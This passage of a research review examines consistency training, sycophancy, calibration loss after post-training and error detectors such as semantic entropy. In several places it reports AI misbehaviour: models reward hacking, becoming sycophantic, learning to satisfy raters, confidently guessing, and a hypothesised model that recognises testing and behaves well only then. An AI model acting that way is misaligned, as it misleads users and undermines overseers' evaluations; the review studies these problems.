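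A control experiment supports this explanation for reward hacking but not for sycophancy. The researchers trained 20 flawed models of each type on one response per prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of those runs, by 7.1 points on average. Average sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points), whereas it rose with four of the five self-labelling methods. Something in the scoring, filtering or revision therefore seems to increase sycophancy. But the rate of sycophantic responses varied little with their score, so the theorem doesn't explain the increase.

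### Why the earlier experiments came out differently

According to Africa and Mani, BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in the earlier work because those models' answers to clean prompts were mostly sound. Carrying those answers over to prompts with cues spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic, so the target answers were often sycophantic too.

This is convincing as a general principle and matches the warning from Irpan and colleagues about consistently unsafe models, but it is harder to apply to the GCD task. The paper's example of a clean prompt asks only for the GCD of 56 and 21. A model might get that wrong, but the prompt contains no user's claim for it to agree with. Damage from the training could also explain why BCT and ACT had such different effects in the two studies.

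The effect of the self-labelling methods depends heavily on the starting model. They raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Across all five models of up to 20 billion parameters, the average increase was about 4 points. If each model counts equally, the base Llama accounts for nearly all of that. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the increase may be rare in practice, but developers who apply consistency training to a base model would be more likely to see it. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards.

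### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres and colleagues base their case for wider consistency training on a weakness of ordinary training, which rates each response separately. Either answer about MSG might look acceptable by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two. They propose a function $\phi$ that equals 0 when a model's responses to related prompts fit together and −1 when they don't. Training would then maximise

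$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,E[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal L$ is an ordinary training objective, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. For sycophancy, the related prompts ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and the responses should have the same meaning. For factual knowledge, the rule could require opposite verdicts on statements that contradict each other.

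The argument's main appeal is that checking whether two responses conflict is often easier than writing the correct response, so developers could use language models to do the checking on a large scale. But as with MedGemma's agreement loss, a consistent wrong answer about MSG would score as well as a consistent right one. Only $\mathcal L$ can favour the right answer, and only if it rewards truth. The paper's formula for calibration defines consistency as a match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and the authors note that this requires an outside source of correct answers.

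Pres and colleagues accept that a model could become consistent in useless ways, for instance by giving such cautious answers that it never contradicts itself. They propose having $\mathcal L$ reward helpful, specific responses, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. Either would discourage empty answers without guaranteeing true ones. They also point out that training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy. If a model is already sycophantic, keeping it close to its earlier behaviour preserves the sycophancy.

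Another objection is that consistency training could make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context. Pres and colleagues leave this as an open empirical question, but argue that more predictable and explainable behaviour could be worth some loss of accuracy where the stakes are high. The BCT experiments offer some evidence of rigidity, since GPT-3.5's accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, the success rate of attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But on another test, the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

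In an appendix, Pres and colleagues warn that if human ratings define what counts as consistent, a model may learn to satisfy the raters instead, and that people are easily persuaded by plausible explanations. They therefore recommend using human feedback sparingly, and accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty.

Their deepest concern is that strong pressure to be consistent could make a model form a stable representation of itself. Such a model might recognise when developers are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that tests for deception and situational awareness remain essential, but that consistency should make oversight easier overall. A deceptive model would have to give consistent answers across many related questions, and one trained to describe its behaviour accurately might simply report its intentions. They present no experiments to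 support this. The reply also depends on comparing a model's descriptions with its behaviour, because a model could give the same false account of itself every time.

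## What ordinary post-training does to calibration

Most experiments with consistency training did not measure calibration. But consistency training is one kind of *post-training*, the training that follows a model's initial stage of text prediction, and researchers have measured how other kinds affect calibration.

The best-known example of post-training harming calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI plotted the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right. The two nearly matched before post-training but clearly differed afterwards. The same post-training brought large gains in truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, and left average scores on multiple-choice exams about the same. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so outsiders can't tell which step caused the change in calibration.

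### Three kinds of confidence

GPT-4's plots used *token probabilities*, the probabilities a model computes for the words of its answer. A *stated percentage* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The *frequency among samples* is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning, for example 45 out of 50 for Canberra.

For a one-word answer, the token probability should be close to the answer's frequency across runs. The two can differ when a model reasons before answering. By the time it writes "Canberra", its reasoning has already reached that answer, so the token probability may be near 100% even if another run would have ended at Sydney. The stated percentage is generated text and need not match either.

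Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU. The table shows each model before post-training and after it, in the second case with the usual chat formatting:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.348 → 0.513 |
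| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.454 → 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.456 → 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.521 → 0.677 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six. Stated percentages were already poorly calibrated in the base models, so post-training had less room to worsen them. The method also makes them look bad, because the researchers asked each model about all four options in turn. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that says "95%" every time gets an ECE of 0.70. In earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was the better calibrated kind in models trained on human feedback.

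Part of the loss in calibration comes from the chat format. Post-training alone raised the token-probability ECE by 13.1 points on average, and chat formatting added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The difference averaged 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "high". Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it therefore improved calibration without retraining.

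### Confident errors on factual questions

A model may invent a name or a date and be nearly certain of it, which multiple-choice tests don't reveal. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 trivia questions to five open post-trained models and their base versions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training.

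That headline figure overstates the change, because confident right answers became more common too. A user who relies on confidence needs to know what share of the confident answers are wrong, which follows from the paper's counts:

| Model | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, post-trained | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 of 2,475 (4%) | 1,366 of 5,499 (25%) | 0.097 → 0.378 |
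| Qwen3 8B | 50 of 1,935 (3%) | 1,768 of 6,908 (26%) | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 of 1,444 (3%) | 596 of 5,592 (11%) | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 of 1,746 (3%) | 560 of 5,326 (11%) | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 of 2,831 (4%) | 2,061 of 8,788 (23%) | 0.066 → 0.371 |

In a calibrated model, at most 5% of the answers given with at least 95% confidence are wrong. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the post-trained models do.

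Many of these errors are also stable. When the researchers drew ten more samples for each confident error, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same false answer. The training used no consistency reward, so ordinary post-training can produce stable errors by itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main results, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6%, but a breakdown by benchmark implies that it rises from about 36% to 48%. Confident errors multiply in both sets of figures. Huang and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the changed weights and little to chat formatting, but their own test only partly supports this. Removing the chat format reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 63, 92 and 18 in the base models. The changed weights clearly matter, but the chat format accounts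 for more than half of the increase in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B.

The Tülu 3 family of models is public at every stage of training, so we can see where the change happens. In the base model, 4% of confident answers were wrong. The share rose to 8% after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example responses. It was 12% after preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one, and 13% after reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Answer lengths barely changed between stages, so they can't explain the trend.

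### Why base models are calibrated at all

Base models become calibrated without being trained for it, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measured the third kind of confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, having another model group them by meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and taking the largest group's share.

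Suppose a base model puts 70% on its favoured meaning across a set of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy, the loss used in text prediction, is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60%, to match its accuracy, would reduce the loss to 0.673. A model that has finished training should have no such easy improvement left, so its confidence should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no improvement of this type is available. They argue less formally that training finds such an improvement whenever it is easy to learn.

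It is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. This condition leads to three predictions, which the researchers tested in more than 650 evaluations on maths and trivia:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Nearly all were, including models with under a billion parameters, and in whole sentences as well as single words.
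- Post-training that doesn't use cross-entropy may break calibration. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one with preference training was badly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning did better.
- Step-by-step reasoning may break it too, because the model can't foresee where the reasoning will end. On maths, base models that reasoned became *underconfident*. Their most common answer was almost always right but won only a modest share of the samples.

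In the last result, making samples agree more would improve calibration, as it would have at first in the majority-vote experiments on AIME.

Long texts are another exception to the rule that base models are calibrated. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the randomness of generated text with the model's average loss on human text. The two should be equal. In base models the randomness was too high and grew as the text went on. Instruction tuning reduced it but made the models worse at predicting human text, and in the largest models it reduced randomness too much.

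### What a right-or-wrong reward does to a 60% answer

Reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model can narrow many questions down to two candidates, and the candidate it favours is right 60% of the time. If it gives the favoured answer with frequency $s$, its average reward is

$$0.6s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.2s$$

This keeps rising until $s$ reaches 1. The table compares the reward with three measures that depend on the match between $s$ and 60%:

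| Frequency of the favoured answer | Average reward | Cross-entropy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

So the reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer, while cross-entropy is lowest when it gives that answer 60% of the time. Always giving the likelier answer is sensible when the model can answer only once, but the answer's frequency then no longer reflects the model's doubt. This calculation applies to new questions, where the model can rely only on its habits. On training questions, the answer key eventually pushes the model to the right candidate, whichever it is.

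As with majority-vote rewards, a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the sharpening. A penalty of strength $\beta$ lets the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If that answer starts at a probability of 60%, it rises to 92% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 99% with $\beta = 0.05$.

Preference training has a similar tendency. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

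$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This loss falls as $\Delta$ grows and never reaches its minimum, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap, even between two responses about a person the model knows nothing about. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$ that is lower when the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it. After a single pass the difference was only 39 errors. ECE still rose with the ceiling, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, so it slowed the damage without preventing it.

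### Is supervised fine-tuning safe?

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so in theory it should preserve calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong* by training Qwen3 4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning cut average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning repaired earlier damage to its calibration.

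This is a very favourable setting, however, because the training data came from the same seven tasks as the test and included examples in which the model had to judge its own answers. The choice of examples also matters. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the dataset's human-written solutions instead reduced it to 83.1%.

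Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. The share of Tülu 3's confident answers that were wrong doubled during supervised fine-tuning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration, and suggests that a mismatch between training data and test questions is the cause. Cross-entropy rewards calibration only on the data it is computed on. *Label smoothing*, which trains the model to give the target slightly less than 100% probability, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset with little loss of accuracy. For models that answer questions about images, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

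### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood. A model that developers select for high scores on such tests will learn to guess.

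They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. Right answers earn 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and wrong answers lose $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected scores are:

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
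| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the target.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Training for agreement could make the model give the same wrong date every time, but it would become more truthful only by abstaining or learning the date.

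The base-model part of their theory also shows how much calibration differs from truthfulness. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that avoids these errors by saying "I don't know" to everything it hasn't memorised must be miscalibrated in their sense, because it no longer matches the distribution of the text.

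Published replies mostly extend the argument or add other explanations. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts and generalises it, arguing that calibration gets worse because benchmarks reward accuracy and almost none of them measure calibration. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats it as one of three complementary explanations. Another is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer claims that errors are inevitable with a counterexample, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' proof because the program avoids errors by declining to answer.

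The third explanation adds sycophancy as a source of false answers, because human raters prefer responses that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention wouldn't remove that pressure. The proof about guessing also describes an ideal test-taker, and doesn't establish how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of real models. Guessing by itself doesn't ruin calibration, because a model could answer every question and still report 5% confidence in its wild guesses if its training rewarded that.

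### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model that reason. Their model writes an answer and a stated confidence $q$, and earns

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of

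$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance scores 0.16, so the model still does best by choosing the likelier answer. Claiming 100% confidence in the 60% answer would lower its average score to 0.20.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that is 60% sure of its answer would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Answering honestly would earn it 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would earn 0.

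The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other datasets. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

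| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on HotpotQA only because the model was right more often. The model's ECE and Brier score both equaled its error rate of 0.37, which is what happens when a model claims about 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

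The token probabilities of the same model's answers had almost the same ECE, 0.36, but an AUROC of 0.72. They were far too high overall but tended to be lower for wrong answers. Right-or-wrong training had left the stated percentages useless for spotting errors, but the token probabilities kept much of their information.

On maths, the Brier term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.9% against 72.7%). A version first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration on other datasets, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

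The Brier term also made the model's confidence more coherent. If only one answer can be right, confidence in the different answers a model gives should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were still too high, though closer to 100% than with the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues got this gain without rewarding agreement, but they needed an answer key. If a majority vote replaced the key, the Brier term would teach the model to predict how often its answer wins the vote.

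*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of calibration, the ability to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a bell curve with a given mean. Baldelli and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean uncertainty about facts, so a model could pass their test and still be 95% sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney. They trained 12 models on this task. On types of distribution absent from the training, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four, and the models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Some became worse at arithmetic. The results still show a limit to stability as a goal, because someone who asks for a random city wants the answers to vary.

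### What carries over to stability training

None of these studies trained a model for agreement, so they can't show how much a consistency term adds to the effects of ordinary post-training. Comparisons between base and post-trained models also reflect several changes at once, including new data, chat formatting and two or three training stages.

In stability training too, calibration depends on the target. Training on predictions averaged over different wordings can preserve uncertainty, as cross-entropy on varied data does, while training on majority labels should make the model more confident, much as a right-or-wrong reward does. The effect also depends on the starting model. Most post-trained models are already overconfident, so averaging can improve their calibration, as it did in four of the six guard models, while majority labels would make them more overconfident.

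Adding correct labels to a consistency reward protects accuracy, but it doesn't protect calibration if the reward only counts right answers. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a perfect answer key still reported near-certain confidence on questions it got wrong. The loss that stopped MedGemma from always answering yes used cross-entropy, which, unlike such a reward, penalises unjustified certainty.

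Whatever labels are used, making answers stable across samples also means that their frequency among samples no longer reflects the model's doubt. The model could still state 60% confidence, and a Brier reward could in principle keep that figure calibrated even as the answers stop varying. Testing this would require training one post-trained model on the same data with and without a consistency term, and measuring all three kinds of confidence before and after.

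## Error detection that depends on disagreement between answers

A model that is unsure of an answer often gives a different one when asked again. Several methods for catching errors involve asking a question repeatedly and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. Training that makes the answers agree removes this warning, even if the answers are still wrong.

### Semantic entropy

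The best known of these methods is *semantic entropy*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. One of their examples is a question about the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. With the same prompt each time, a model sometimes gave that answer and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method works as follows:

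1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling on.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" therefore count as one answer.
3. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$.
4. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the system flags the question or declines to answer it.

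| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.97 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.49 |
| All different | 3.32 |

This is the simpler version of the method. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and performs about the same.

Farquhar and colleagues tested older models, including Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.691, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Grouping answers by meaning can also wrongly indicate uncertainty, as it did when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others.

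Later methods are designed to avoid generating ten answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, describes several that use a model's internal activity while it produces a single answer. Two of them have reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Those figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show how much better the newer methods are.

### Sampling across wordings

If one wording misleads a model, all ten samples may agree on the same wrong answer. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore spread the samples over paraphrases. They collected 12 answers per question and measured how well the spread of those answers predicted errors. The table gives AUROCs on two sets of factual questions:

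| Model and test | One wording, 12 samples | Four wordings, 3 samples each | Six wordings, 2 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

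Paraphrasing improved error detection in the post-trained models without lowering their accuracy. Making the sampling more random also improved detection, but accuracy fell. The gain, measured by AUROC, was in the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but could greatly change the ECE.

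Disagreement across wordings can come from doubt about the answer or from sensitivity to phrasing. For a yes/no question, let $p_i$ be the probability of yes under wording $i$ and $\bar p$ the average over $n$ wordings. As in generalizability theory, the variance of the answers splits into a sampling part and a wording part:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

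Suppose one model gives Canberra and Sydney a 50% chance each under every wording. Another gives Canberra 100% under half of the wordings and Sydney 100% under the rest. The total variance is 0.25 for both models, but it is all sampling variance in the first and all wording variance in the second. The second model would look certain to anyone who sampled only one wording.

Cox and colleagues use a version of this split that allows answers to be partly similar. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with four wordings of each question, the wording part alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.870, the sampling part alone with 0.869, and the total with 0.874. Sensitivity to wording therefore predicted errors as well as uncertainty under a single wording did, and the two largely overlapped.

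The same formula shows how the choice of training target affects detection. In the earlier example of five wordings with yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the wording variance is 0.052 and the sampling variance is 0.188, for a total of 0.240. If training moves every wording to the average of 0.6, the total stays at 0.240, and repeated sampling of any wording will reveal it. If training instead makes the model certain of the majority answer, the total falls to zero, and repeated sampling will produce no disagreement to detect.

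### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It uses labelled questions to find the score cutoff that would have included the right answer 90% of the time. For a new question, it then includes every answer whose score passes this cutoff.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones, and rewording can break that assumption. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set the cutoff on original questions and tested it on reworded ones. They trained a small classifier to predict the right option from the language model's internal activity, then averaged its predictions over six wordings. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five tests with six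 options per question:

| Source of the scores | Sets containing the right answer | Average set size | Options that change when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's probabilities, six wordings averaged | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on original questions, one wording | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier also trained on paraphrases, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
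| Same classifier, six wordings averaged | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the reduction in set size came from the classifier, which needs correct labels for training. Averaging over wordings made the sets somewhat steadier, but only when combined with the classifier. Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets less steady and missed the 90% target.

Conformal prediction can still meet its coverage guarantee when a model makes many stable errors, but the prediction sets become less useful. Suppose a model gives the right option almost no probability on 15% of questions. For the sets to include the right answer 90% of the time, the cutoff must admit options with almost no probability, so most sets will contain nearly every option. The guarantee also applies only on average, so a user can't tell which sets lack the right answer. Because stability training changes a model's scores,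 a developer would need to set a new cutoff afterwards.

### Errors that repeated sampling misses

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the size of this gap. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gave with random sampling off. They then tested detectors separately on these stable errors and on errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

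| Detector | Errors that varied | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. If all samples agree, the entropy is zero or close to it, so hardly any right answer can score lower. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. Stable errors also look more like right answers in the model's probabilities and internal activity.

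Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers were much rarer in larger models, while stable errors were about as common or slightly more common. A detector based on disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by whether changes to the phrasing, instructions or sampling settings could fix them without adding hints. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most errors consistently. On factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of errors. For 36%, every variation produced a wrong answer, though not always the same one. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary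 errors that vary.

For a typical error in this group, Llama gave the right answer to only 13% of paraphrases and Gemma to 17%, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The 62% therefore does not mean that the models mostly knew the answers. Training on the majority answer across wordings would usually eliminate the right answer in such cases.

### Asking a second model

Different models often make different stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect errors. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two classifiers' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B's stable errors on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained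 the classifiers on a different dataset, adding it raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

Part of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.825 using Qwen's own activity, 0.874 using only Llama 3.1 70B's, and 0.879 using both. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama, which scored only 0.813 by itself, still raised the combined score to 0.845. A second model is therefore useful even when it is weaker, if it makes different mistakes. It offers less protection against widespread misconceptions, which both models may have learned.

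### What happens if every answer becomes unanimous

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, several times each, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them:

| | All samples agree | Samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is right | 50 | 10 |
| Most common answer is wrong | 10 | 30 |

If the system answers only when all samples agree, it answers 60 of the 100 questions and gets 50 right, an accuracy of 83%. If training then makes the samples agree on every question without changing the most common answer to any of them, the system answers all 100 questions and its accuracy falls to 60%. The rule's AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.5.

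The model itself is no less accurate than before, but the system now gives 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than a third of the benefit from a right one. To restore 83% accuracy, the training would also have to correct 23 of the 40 errors.

### The closest evidence

No one appears to have published a test of a disagreement-based detector on the same model before and after stability training. The closest comparisons involve ordinary post-training. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51, close to chance, on instruction-tuned ones. Voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of confident errors in Llama 3 8B.

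The damage varies between models. Liu asked Qwen3-14B each TruthfulQA question ten times and grouped the answers by shared word pairs. All ten fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained version. Among other post-trained models, the share was only 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for a Tülu 3 model. The share also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, it was 40% with word pairs and 79% with a looser measure of similarity in meaning.

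Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily harm error detection. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a right-or-wrong reward. The average AUROC of semantic entropy over four datasets rose from 0.747 to 0.767 for Llama and barely changed for Qwen and Mistral. Unlike a majority-vote reward, which can favour agreement on wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward favours agreement only when the answer is right.

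*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) proposes training models to minimize semantic entropy, because answers tend to be more accurate when entropy is low. But if training drives entropy to zero on every question, entropy can no longer be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

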